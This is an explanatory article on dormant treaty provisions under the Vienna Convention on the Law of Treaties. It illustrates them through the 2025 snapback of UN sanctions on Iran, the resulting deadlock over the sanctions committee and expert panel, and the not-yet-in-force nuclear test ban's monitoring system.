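# Dormant treaty provisions and their activation in arms control and AI agreements

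## What it means for a treaty rule to be dormant

A dormant treaty provision is a rule that states have agreed on but do not now apply. The treaty that contains the rule may not be in force yet, or the parties may have suspended it. The rule may apply only after an event that has not happened, or it may bind every party even though no government has used it. Arms control treaties contain many such rules, since governments often accept a right of inspection years before anyone exercises it. Under some proposed agreements on artificial intelligence, states would likewise accept limits now that would take effect later.

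Whether a dormant rule ever takes effect depends on three things that are easily confused. The rule is the text that says what a state must do, allow or refrain from doing. The trigger is the event or decision that makes the rule apply, and a description of it must include who may invoke it and who may block it. The machinery is the bodies, staff, money, equipment and data needed to verify or enforce the rule. Activation is the step by which the rule starts or resumes applying. A rule can stay dormant because its machinery is missing, as when a treaty gives inspectors a clear right of entry but no inspectors exist, or because its trigger is blocked, as when a trained inspectorate waits for years because one government withholds its vote.

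Most of the law on rules and triggers comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how treaties between states begin, bind, pause and end. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted it, and a conference in Vienna completed the text in May 1969. According to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), the official British print, it entered into force on 27 January 1980. The Convention was therefore itself dormant for more than ten years, although governments used it during that time. In the 1971 papers published as the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, US officials described it as "already generally recognized as the authoritative guide" to treaty law. It contains very little on machinery, and no article obliges a state to pay for inspectors or keep them trained.

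In a hypothetical treaty, states A and B agree to limit their missile production, and one clause lets A send inspectors to a missile factory in B. The inspectors would need a weighbridge at the gate, to check what the lorries carry out, and the factory's production logs, to learn how many missiles B has already built. B could replace the weighbridge in a few months but could never replace the logs. Whether B must admit the inspectors, and whether it may get rid of the weighbridge or the logs, depends on the condition the clause is in.

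| Condition of the clause | Must B admit A's inspectors? | May B dismantle what they would need? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed but not in force | No | Yes, short of defeating the treaty's purpose (Article 18) |
| Provisionally applied | Yes, until B gives notice that it will not join (Article 25) | No, while provisional application lasts |
| In force, waiting for a trigger | Not before the trigger | Not in order to frustrate the clause (Article 26) |
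| In force but unused | Yes, on A's first request | Not in order to frustrate the clause (Article 26) |
| Suspended | No, while the suspension lasts | Not if this tends to obstruct resumption (Article 72) |
| Ended but restorable | No | Yes, unless the treaty or other law forbids it (Articles 43 and 70) |

### Before the treaty is in force

Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force in the manner and on the date its text specifies. If the text doesn't specify these, the treaty enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound, which for arms treaties normally requires ratification, not just signature. A few clauses, such as those on ratification and entry into force, apply as soon as the negotiators adopt the text, because the treaty could not enter into force without them. The inspection clause is not one of these, so B is not obliged to let A inspect.

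B does owe some restraint under Article 18. A state that has signed, subject to ratification, must refrain from acts that "would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified owes the same restraint while it waits for the treaty to enter into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The Convention sets no number of years for undue delay. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) explains that some treaties take a very long time to come into force and some never do. The nuclear test ban, which is not in force although its monitors are operating, is an extreme case.

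This protects the factory less than the Commission wanted. Its draft would have barred acts "tending to frustrate the object" of a treaty, and would have bound states even while they were still negotiating. The final text places no duty on negotiators and covers only acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. B could probably remove the weighbridge, since it can build another. It is less clear that B could burn the logs. If the treaty caps B's total stock and the logs are the only evidence of the starting figure, burning them could leave A permanently unable to check the limit. But if B has only signed, it can escape the duty by announcing that it will not join, and then burn the logs the next day.

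Provisional application gives A more, because B must admit inspectors before the treaty enters into force. Article 25 lets states agree to apply all or part of a treaty during that period, so A and B could start inspections at once while their parliaments debate the rest. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties*, completed in 2021, is meant to help states with doubts about how such arrangements start, end and bind. Under its sixth guideline, in the text published by the United Nations, provisional application produces "a legally binding obligation to apply the treaty". A report to the Commission summarises earlier debates in which governments broadly accepted that provisional application has legal effects and that a breach has consequences. B also may not wreck the weighbridge in the meantime, because the 1966 commentary counts provisionally applied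 treaties among those that states must perform in good faith.

The weakness of provisional application is that it is easy to end. B only has to notify A that it does not intend to become a party, and Article 25 sets no notice period, so a state that relies on provisional application for inspections can lose them as soon as it is notified. The same notice would also release B from Article 18 if B had only signed. The International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject called provisional application "transitory" and warned against using it to avoid ratification.

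### In force, but not in use

Once the treaty is in force, Article 26 requires both states to perform it in good faith. Suppose that the clause allows a visit only after a joint commission has found reasonable grounds for suspicion. Until then, B may refuse visits without breaking any rule. Whether A can activate the clause depends on how the commission votes. If A's members can carry the vote alone, they can activate it at a single meeting. If the commission works by consensus, B can withhold its agreement, and the clause may stay dormant for the life of the treaty. The duty of good faith arguably limits B's freedom to do this, but A would have trouble proving that a "no" vote was dishonest.

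B has less freedom to dismantle than to refuse. Some members of the International Law Commission wanted the good-faith article to expressly ban acts calculated to frustrate the treaty, but the Commission left the ban out because it considered it "clearly implicit". So B may take up the weighbridge to repair the road, but may not scrap it to leave later inspectors with nothing to weigh with. B also cannot demolish the factory to escape inspection and then plead that inspection has become impossible. Article 61 allows a state to end a treaty when an indispensable object is permanently lost, and the Commission had in mind losses such as a sunken island or a dried-up river. A state cannot use this ground if its own breach caused the loss.

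Other clauses let state A inspect a site in state B on request, without a commission or a finding. If A has not asked for thirty years, B must still admit its inspectors the first time it does. The long disuse is much more likely to have weakened the states' practical ability to carry out inspections than B's obligation to allow them. The International Law Commission considered making disuse, or "desuetude", a separate ground for ending a treaty and decided against it. Disuse ends a treaty only where the parties' conduct implies that they have consented to abandon it. A's silence is poor evidence of consent, because a state can value a right of inspection without using it. The case for abandonment would be stronger if A had disbanded its inspectors, B had stopped keeping logs, and neither had complained.

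### Suspension

Suspending a treaty pauses the duty to perform it but leaves the treaty in existence. Article 57 allows suspension where the treaty provides for it, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 58 lets some parties to a multilateral treaty suspend provisions among themselves, unless the treaty prohibits this. If a third state, C, belonged to the missile treaty, A and B could agree not to inspect each other for a year, as long as this did not affect C's rights or obligations and was compatible with the treaty's purpose. They would normally have to tell C beforehand.

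Article 60 is more contentious because it lets one state act against another's will. It applies after a material breach, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If B turns away A's inspectors, A has a good case for suspending the treaty, in whole or in part, or for ending it. B might argue that the treaty is about missiles and that inspection is a detail, but the Commission chose the word "material" over "fundamental" because an ancillary provision can be essential to carrying out a treaty and may be the reason a state joined.

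When a treaty has more than two parties, Article 60 allows several responses to a breach. The other parties can act by unanimous agreement, and a state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. The Commission saw that this would not be enough for disarmament, because a state that limits its own missiles owes that restraint to every party and cannot rearm against the violator alone without breaching its obligation to the rest. Where one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party", any of the others may therefore suspend the treaty with respect to itself without asking first. This helps the threatened state, but it also means that one violation can make the whole treaty dormant.

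A state has to invoke the breach for any of this to happen, and under Article 45 it can lose the right to do so if it knows the facts and carries on as though the treaty were working normally. Article 65 sets the procedure for invoking any ground in the Convention. The state notifies the other parties of the measure it proposes and its reasons, then waits at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. It may go ahead if no party objects. If one does, the parties must seek a settlement by peaceful means such as negotiation or arbitration. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, Article 66 normally lets any party to the dispute start conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. The Commission's draft did not include conciliation. According to its commentary, if the parties reached deadlock, each government would judge the situation and "act as good faith demands".

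In July 2025, Ukraine tried to suspend the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel mines, as recorded in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025). The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) identifies Ukraine as the first state to refuse obligations under that treaty during an ongoing armed conflict. The very short declaration, as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), invokes the Vienna Convention without naming an article, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to give reasons. It took effect immediately.

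According to Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law from Challenges to Mine* (2025), Ukraine bases its argument on Article 62, which in narrow conditions allows suspension after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Human Rights Watch replies that Article 62 does not apply during armed conflict, but the article contains no such exception. Article 73 leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty, and the Commission deliberately kept that question out of its draft. Human Rights Watch has a stronger argument in the wording of the mine ban, which prohibits use "under any circumstances".

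Austria, France, the United Kingdom and others sent objections or similar communications to the UN. Responsible Statecraft argues that under Article 65 these should halt the suspension. The text supports that reading, since a state may proceed on its own only if no party has objected, but there was nobody to enforce it. The UN's head of disarmament affairs had written in July that the parties must settle any dispute among themselves. They did so at a meeting in December 2025. The meeting's final report, quoted in Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, declares that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mines* accordingly treats Ukraine's statement as having no legal effect. This is the other parties' considered view, not a court judgment, but it puts Ukraine in breach if it acts on the suspension.

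When a suspension is valid, Article 72(1) frees the states it covers from performing the treaty towards each other for as long as it lasts. B may therefore turn away A's inspectors until the suspension ends. If B has suspended the treaty only towards A, it must still admit inspectors from C. When the suspension ends, the duty resumes without a new signature or ratification.

The same paragraph leaves the legal relations between the parties otherwise unaffected. The "legal nexus" between them, as the International Law Commission calls it, stays intact, and only the operation of the provisions stops. B is still a party, and to leave for good it has to withdraw by a route the treaty or the Convention allows. A fixed term also keeps running, so a treaty can expire while suspended, as New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, did in February 2026 after Russia's disputed suspension. The Convention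 sets no maximum length for a suspension, a gap that Caroline Zisette criticises in a student post for the Fordham International Law Journal, *Treaties in Limbo*. The parties can agree to change these effects.

The second paragraph requires the parties, during the suspension, to refrain from "acts tending to obstruct the resumption of the operation of the treaty". The Commission thought that this duty followed from the idea of suspension, but its draft was weaker and covered only acts tending to make resumption impossible. Under the draft, B could have torn up the weighbridge at the factory gate, because it could build another and the loss would only delay resumption. That is hard to defend under the final text, because A's inspectors would return to a gate where they could weigh nothing for months. Burning the logs fails either test if the inspections cannot work without them.

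The duty also falls on A, but here the text is less clear because Article 72 refers to acts. B could fairly complain that A is obstructing resumption if A dissolves its inspectorate and sells the instruments, but it is difficult to identify any act if A merely stops hiring and the inspectors retire one by one. The Convention therefore protects the rule during a suspension much better than it protects the staff needed to carry it out.

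### Ended, with a way back

Termination goes further, because Article 70 releases the parties from any further duty to perform. It leaves in place rights and legal situations that the treaty created before it ended. A keeps any claim it has over an inspection that B wrongly refused last year, but B no longer has to admit inspectors. Article 70 has no counterpart to the ban on obstructing resumption, so B may also demolish the weighbridge and destroy the logs, unless another rule of international law requires it to keep them.

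A rule that has ended can return without the parties' fresh consent only if a text provides for its return. Article 70 applies unless "the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree". A and B could therefore agree that inspections end after ten years and return if either side tests a new missile. They would be wise to add a duty to keep the logs and the weighbridge in the meantime, because the general law does not impose one.

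A UN Security Council resolution is not a treaty, even when it imposes similar duties. Article 2 of the Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, whereas a resolution is a decision of a UN organ. Member states must carry out the Council's binding decisions because they accepted that duty in the UN Charter. If the Council had ordered B to admit inspectors, B could not suspend the order under Article 60 by citing A's breach, and the three-month period in Article 65 would not apply. Nor do these articles govern the return of measures that the Council has ended. The resolution itself specifies who can start that process, how long it takes and whose vote can stop it. Such a resolution can provide for snapback, the automatic return of earlier measures unless a decision keeps them lifted. The UN sanctions on Iran returned this way in 2025.

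## The UN sanctions on Iran that returned in 2025

The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported Iran to the UN Security Council for not cooperating with an investigation into undeclared activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. It ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran carried on. In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), usually called the Iran nuclear deal, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Under the deal, Iran would limit its uranium enrichment and accept far more inspection, and the UN sanctions would end.

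The negotiators also had to decide what would happen if Iran broke the deal. Under the Council's normal procedure, new sanctions would require a new resolution, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto it. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, avoids this problem. Once a party complains, the old sanctions return unless the Council votes to prevent it.

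### How a veto can restore sanctions

The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement on Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) contains the resolution's text. Paragraph 7 terminated seven earlier resolutions as soon as the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out its first commitments, which it did on 16 January 2016 (United Nations, 2016). Paragraph 12 allows six of the seven to take effect again, although they were terminated rather than suspended. The seventh had only extended the term of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

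The process starts when a "JCPOA participant State" notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal. No court or inspector has to confirm the complaint. The EU cannot give notice, because it is not a state. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the six old resolutions terminated. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must submit one. If the Council has not adopted it by the end of the thirtieth day, the old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time, "in the same manner as they applied before".

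A Council resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto, so a permanent member can normally protect an ally from sanctions. Russia alone, for example, could block new sanctions on Iran. Here, however, the draft before the Council continues the sanctions relief, so a veto ends the relief. If the United Kingdom gives notice and then votes against the draft, the sanctions return even if the other fourteen members vote for it. Russia and China cannot veto the sanctions' return, because it does not require a resolution. A notice from Germany alone would be weaker, because Germany is not a permanent member and has no veto. The sanctions would then return only if a permanent member voted against the draft or fewer than nine members voted for it.

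The notifying state can stop the process during the 30 days by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved. Paragraph 13 also records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of the old resolutions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. A state that triggered the snapback would probably lose what was left of the deal.

The mechanism was also due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption day, when Resolution 2231 would expire under paragraph 8. After that, the old resolutions could not return, and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. Under paragraph 9, Resolution 2231 would not expire if the old resolutions had already returned.

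### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, while Iran was still complying, and reimposed American sanctions. In 2020 his administration tried to use the snapback anyway. The UN embargo on arms sales to Iran was about to expire under a five-year clause in Resolution 2231, and restoring the old resolutions would have kept an embargo in place. In Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back*, Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains that the attempt failed because the Council's president said the United States was no longer a "participant" in the deal and so could not trigger the snapback.

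The United States had some support in the text, because paragraph 10 names it as one of the "JCPOA participants" and no paragraph removes a state that leaves. But the snapback was meant to protect states when another party failed to perform the deal, and the United States had itself stopped performing it. It is hard to see why a state should keep the remedy after giving up the obligations.

The sanctions return automatically 30 days after a valid notification, whether or not the Council votes, so their return depended on whether the American letter counted as a notification. The deal's remaining participants took the view that it did not, which meant the 30 days had never begun. A later United Nations report quotes a statement that Resolution 2231 remained "fully in force". No permanent member could veto the snapback, but the state invoking it still needed other governments and UN officials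 to accept that it was entitled to do so.

### The notice of August 2025

Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, the year after the United States withdrew. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The snapback provision was due to expire in four months. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) offered to extend it for six months if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

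According to *Iran*, a briefing by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, the E3 concluded that Iran had not engaged with the offer. They notified the Council on 28 August. In their letter, they cited more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. The stockpile included several hundred kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent purity, which nobody had been able to account for since the June attacks. They also cited thousands of advanced centrifuges, enrichment at prohibited sites and Iran's cuts to IAEA monitoring.

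Davenport told Just Security that the E3 were in a tough position. If they let the date pass, they would lose the only route to sanctions that Russia and China could not block, but giving notice might lead Iran to retaliate by leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which it has promised to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons. Davenport favoured a limited deal that would postpone the deadline while Iran restored some access.

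South Korea, which held the Council's presidency that month, introduced the required draft on 8 September but delayed the vote while talks continued. The Council rejected the draft on 19 September. Four members voted to continue the relief (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine voted against (Denmark, France, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia, Somalia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. The reverse veto still mattered as a guarantee, because France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have blocked the draft even if Iran had won over the elected members.

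A second draft, from Russia and China, would have extended the deal and Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026. Jewish Virtual Library reproduces the text, which calls this a "technical" extension and allows for a further one. Russia's first version would also have barred the Council from substantive discussion of the deal in the meantime. Western members objected that this would stop the E3 from using the snapback, and the sponsors removed the clause. The final draft required no concession from Iran. It failed on 26 September, with every member voting as it had a week earlier.

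The thirtieth day ended at midnight GMT between 27 and 28 September, which was the evening of the 27th in New York. This is probably why the UN Secretariat dates the return of the sanctions to 27 September, while the British delegate, in a UN transcript, dates it to the 28th.

The restored resolutions are much stricter than the deal. They require Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which the deal had allowed within limits. They also ban plutonium reprocessing and work on heavy-water reactors, restrict ballistic missile work and arms transfers, and freeze the assets of listed people and companies.

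### Whether the sanctions returned at all

Iran, Russia and China say that none of this had any legal effect. One of their arguments, which Sedehi reviews in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, is that the E3 skipped the deal's dispute procedure. Under paragraph 36 of the JCPOA, a complaint goes to a Joint Commission of the participants for 15 days, then to their foreign ministers for 15 more. An advisory board then has 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, and the Commission has five days to consider it. On this view, a state may notify the Council only after these steps. The E3 had started the procedure in 2020, but according to Sedehi the Commission never convened.

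In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Britain replies that the resolution requires only a notification by a participant state. The wording supports this. In paragraph 10 the Council only "encourages" the participants to use the deal's procedures, whereas in paragraph 11 it "decides" that a notification starts the 30 days. Paragraph 11 also provides for the Council to take account of "any opinion" from the advisory board, which suggests that there may not be one. Still, the deal is annexed to the resolution, and it is reasonable to read the two together. The E3 had also once relied on the same procedure themselves, when they told Iran that it could not cut back its commitments without exhausting it. This objection is the strongest of those raised, but the resolution's wording better supports the E3.

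Iran also accuses the E3 of bad faith. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Council that Iran had signed an arrangement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September to meet the E3's concerns about inspections. He also said that he had reached an agreement with his French counterpart two days before the final vote, and that American pressure had undone it. The E3 answer that Iran never engaged seriously with their offer of an extension. The Cairo arrangement had no deadlines, and nobody could have checked before the 30 days ended whether Iran was carrying it out. Even if Araghchi's account of the French talks is right, paragraph 13 halts the 30-day process only when the notifying state tells the Council that it is satisfied.

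The third objection concerns the E3's own conduct. Iran, Russia and China say that the E3 went along with American sanctions after 2018, kept some of their own and failed to deliver the trade that Iran was supposed to gain. They argue that a party that does not perform its obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to reject claims at the outset on the ground that the claimant lacks "clean hands", although it has left open whether the argument could succeed later in a case. Sedehi thinks the objection would be stronger if it were based on reciprocity and good faith.

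The E3 can reply that paragraph 11 lets any participant state give notice, whatever its own record of compliance. They had never left the deal, so the reasoning that defeated the United States in 2020 does not apply to them. To exclude them, the Council would have to judge each participant's compliance before accepting a notice. A state accused of cheating could then delay the snapback by accusing its accusers, the kind of obstruction the mechanism was supposed to prevent.

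Finally, Russia and China say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and ended all UN measures permanently. Under paragraph 9, however, the resolution does not expire if the old resolutions have already returned, so this argument works only if the notice of 28 August was void for some other reason.

The UN Secretariat agrees with the E3 that the sanctions have been reapplied, and it has restored the website and sanctions list of the committee that oversees them. Russia asked the Secretary-General to take the announcement down, arguing that the UN Charter requires officials to stay neutral while Council members disagree. Most Council members also treat the sanctions as binding. In March and June 2026, Russia tried to prevent meetings on them by forcing votes on the agenda. It lost both times by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and could not use its veto because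 the votes were procedural. In 2020, by contrast, the president of the Council refused to accept that the process had begun.

### What governments could change on their own

Even those who accept that the rules returned cannot say that everything needed to apply them came back too.

| Element | After the snapback | Who could prevent its operation |
|---|---|---|
| The six Council resolutions | Apply again, though Iran, Russia and China deny it | Nobody acting alone, except the notifying states during the 30 days |
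| EU and UK sanctions | In place from 29 September 2025 | The EU and the UK themselves |
| The sanctions committee | No agreed chair, and no meetings by June 2026 | Any Council member, by objecting |
| The expert panel | Never staffed; its mandate ended in September 2026 | Any Council member for appointments, any permanent member for renewal |
| Inspection of the bombed nuclear sites | None by September 2026 | Iran |

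The quickest effects came through European law. *Snapback of United Nations (UN), EU and UK Sanctions on Iran* (2025), a client note from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the measures the EU and the United Kingdom announced on 29 September. The EU banned imports of Iranian crude oil and petroleum products, restricted trade in gas, petrochemicals and gold, froze the assets of Iran's central bank and closed EU airports to Iranian cargo flights. Some existing contracts could run until 1 January 2026. The United Kingdom added 71 entries to its list of asset freezes and travel bans.

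Many of these measures go beyond what the Council requires. For example, the UN resolutions contain no general embargo on Iranian oil. The EU and the United Kingdom can enforce their sanctions through their own customs officers, banks and courts without needing a UN committee to meet. The snapback, which Russia and China could not block, gave them an occasion to act and a UN rule to cite.

The economic effect was probably modest. Davenport had predicted this to Just Security before the sanctions returned, because American sanctions had already ended nearly all the business that the deal allowed. The legal effect on arms sales was larger. Iranian drone deliveries to Russia, for instance, would now breach a Council resolution. In an editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, an American ambassador accuses Russia of acquiring Iranian ballistic missiles and of supplying Iran with attack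 helicopters in January 2026, both in breach of the restored resolutions. The UN's expert panel would have been responsible for checking such accusations.

The snapback also ended the "procurement channel" set up by Resolution 2231, through which states had to seek approval before selling Iran goods with nuclear uses. Paragraph 12 of the resolution ends the provisions that created the channel, although Squire Patton Boggs lists it among the controls that apply after the snapback. Oversight of sensitive trade passed back to the old committee, whose members could not agree to meet.

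### A committee that could not meet

The Council created the 1737 Committee through Resolution 1737 in December 2006 to oversee the sanctions. The Committee consists of all fifteen Council members and can add names to the sanctions list, grant exemptions and examine reports of violations. According to Sedehi, its guidelines require consensus for every decision. The chair circulates a proposal, which takes effect if nobody objects within ten days. A meeting's agenda also needs consensus. Any member can therefore stop the Committee's work without a formal veto.

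The Committee has had no agreed chair. The Council normally allots the chairs of all its committees together, and Russia and China would not accept an allocation that treated the 1737 Committee as existing. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes how the United States took over the chair's functions in March 2026, when it held the Council's monthly presidency, and circulated a draft report on the Committee's first six months. Russia and China objected, but the United States still held the briefing, without a report.

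Colombia tried again in June with a draft report covering the whole period since the snapback. According to Security Council Report's summary of the draft, the Committee had held no meetings and had objected to none of the 13 requests it received for exemptions from the asset freeze. It had not approved an American proposal to update the sanctions list, or the eight experts whom the UN's head of political affairs had proposed for the panel. Russia and China blocked this report as well.

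Russia and China responded to each exemption request by writing that they did not recognise the Committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions. Apparently these letters did not count as objections to the exemptions, so the Committee granted the requests. It could therefore loosen the sanctions in individual cases, even though Russia and China stopped it from adding a name to the sanctions list or publishing a report.

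According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, Liberia's delegate proposed a temporary way around the deadlock at the June meeting, in which the Council would ask the Secretary-General to set up interim reporting run by UN staff. This could have supplied some information, but the Committee would still have had no means of acting on it. The deadlock remained in September. Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reports that Russia and China again rejected the Committee's legitimacy, and that the United States would look to partners for other ways to strengthen the sanctions.

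### The veto of the expert panel

The panel was a more serious loss because it was supposed to investigate violations, report on them to the Council and recommend action. Shortly before the sanctions returned, the Iran analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel. The snapback restored the panel's mandate, and the Secretary-General proposed members, but appointing them required consensus in the Committee, so the panel existed for a year with no experts.

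The panel's mandate was also temporary, whereas the Committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. Resolution 1929 created the panel in 2010 for an initial period of one year, and after the snapback its term ran until 26 September 2026. The United States drafted a resolution to extend the term by another year. On 17 September, eleven members voted for the draft, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it, Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

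The reverse veto did not protect the panel that would monitor the sanctions. It applies only to whether sanctions relief continues, which the Council had decided a year earlier. Renewing the panel required an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China could veto. The drafters of Resolution 2231 could have prevented this by letting the panel's mandate run for as long as the sanctions did and letting the Secretary-General appoint its members without the Committee's consent.

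Russia defended its vote by arguing that the snapback had been illegal and the panel had no legal basis. The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, suggested another motive, saying that the panel would have exposed banned dealings between Iran and its partners (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Both explanations may be true, but Russia's record suggests that its objection is not only about Resolution 2231. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, where there had been no snapback to dispute.

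After the veto, the United States said it would stop trying to establish the panel within the Committee. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), it would instead focus on appointing a chair and updating the sanctions list. Russia and China have been able to block both. France said it would study how to ensure enforcement. The Associated Press mentions that willing governments, such as France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, could form a monitoring team, as a group of governments did after the North Korea panel ended.

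*US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reported on 1 October 2026 that the United States was seeking a new body to monitor the sanctions. If this requires a substantive Council decision, Russia or China can veto it too. Governments could form a team outside the Council without their consent. Its reports might be as well informed as a UN panel's, because much of the evidence would probably come from national intelligence either way. But governments that already accuse Iran and Russia of violations would be writing them, so sceptical states would find them easier to dismiss than a panel's.

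### What happened to the inspections

Inspections rest on separate legal arrangements. Like other non-nuclear members of the NPT, Iran must have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, under which inspectors check the nuclear material and sites it declares. The Additional Protocol is an optional supplement that gives the agency more information and access to more places, which helps it look for undeclared activity. Iran had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. Under the nuclear deal, Iran began to apply the Protocol provisionally on 16 January 2016, the day the UN sanctions ended.

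Iran stopped provisionally applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, in response to the American sanctions. This showed the weakness of provisional application, because inspectors lost their wider access within days even though Iran remained in the NPT and its ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in force. Iran also ended other monitoring under the deal, including of the workshops that make centrifuges. France told the Council in September 2025 that the restrictions had cost the IAEA its "continuity of knowledge" about large parts of the programme. This gap, like the one left by the burnt production logs in the missile example, is difficult to repair. Inspectors who return after several years can count the centrifuges they see, but they cannot easily establish how many Iran built while they were away.

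The attacks of June 2025 interrupted the ordinary safeguards as well. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, although its safeguards agreement still obliged it to admit inspectors. The Cairo arrangement of 9 September was meant to restart inspections, but its text stayed secret, and Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, found that Iran and the agency described it differently. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that it gave a "clear understanding of the procedures for inspections". Araghchi said that the nature of the agency's access still had to be discussed. Security Council Report understood that Iran would first report on its highly enriched uranium and then negotiate new inspection procedures for its sites, apparently subject to approval by its Supreme National Security Council.

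When the UN sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend the arrangement. To that extent the snapback set inspections back, much as Iran's warning in paragraph 13 had implied. It is less clear how much access the inspectors lost, because the arrangement set no date for visiting any bombed site, and the IAEA could already visit two sites that the strikes had not hit, the Bushehr power reactor and a research reactor in Tehran. The restored resolutions also order Iran to cooperate with the IAEA, but Iran denies that they are in force.

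The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire in April held only partly, and by September the fighting had escalated again. During this time Iran periodically let inspectors visit some undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones, and it provided no updated reports on its nuclear material. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) puts the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. Grossi has said that this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. The figure predates the June 2025 attacks, and inspectors have not been able to check it since.

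On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Its previous referral, in 2006, led to the six resolutions. The Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act this time, because Russia and China oppose the referral and could veto any new measure. The E3 could not respond to a veto with a second snapback. Iran's ambassador to the agency said that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Two weeks later Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that the country was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

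## The nuclear test ban's monitors, at work before the treaty is in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. It is not in force, but it already has hundreds of monitoring stations, a data centre and a roster of trained inspectors, because the states that signed it agreed to set these up in advance. The stations send data to Vienna around the clock, but the inspectors have no right to enter any country until nine more governments ratify the treaty. The Iran sanctions had the opposite problem, because the rules returned but the bodies that should have applied them could not work.

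### The 44 states that must ratify

Diplomats negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a short history by the international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, recounts that the talks ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity. India was the main holdout. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. The vote bypassed India's objection in Geneva, but the text still let India and 43 other states stop the treaty from entering into force.

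Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains that the list contains the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament and that, according to the IAEA, had nuclear power or research reactors. The list therefore covers the states most able to build a bomb, and none of them has to give up testing while a rival remains free to test. But any of the 44 can keep the treaty dormant by not ratifying, without casting a vote or giving a reason.

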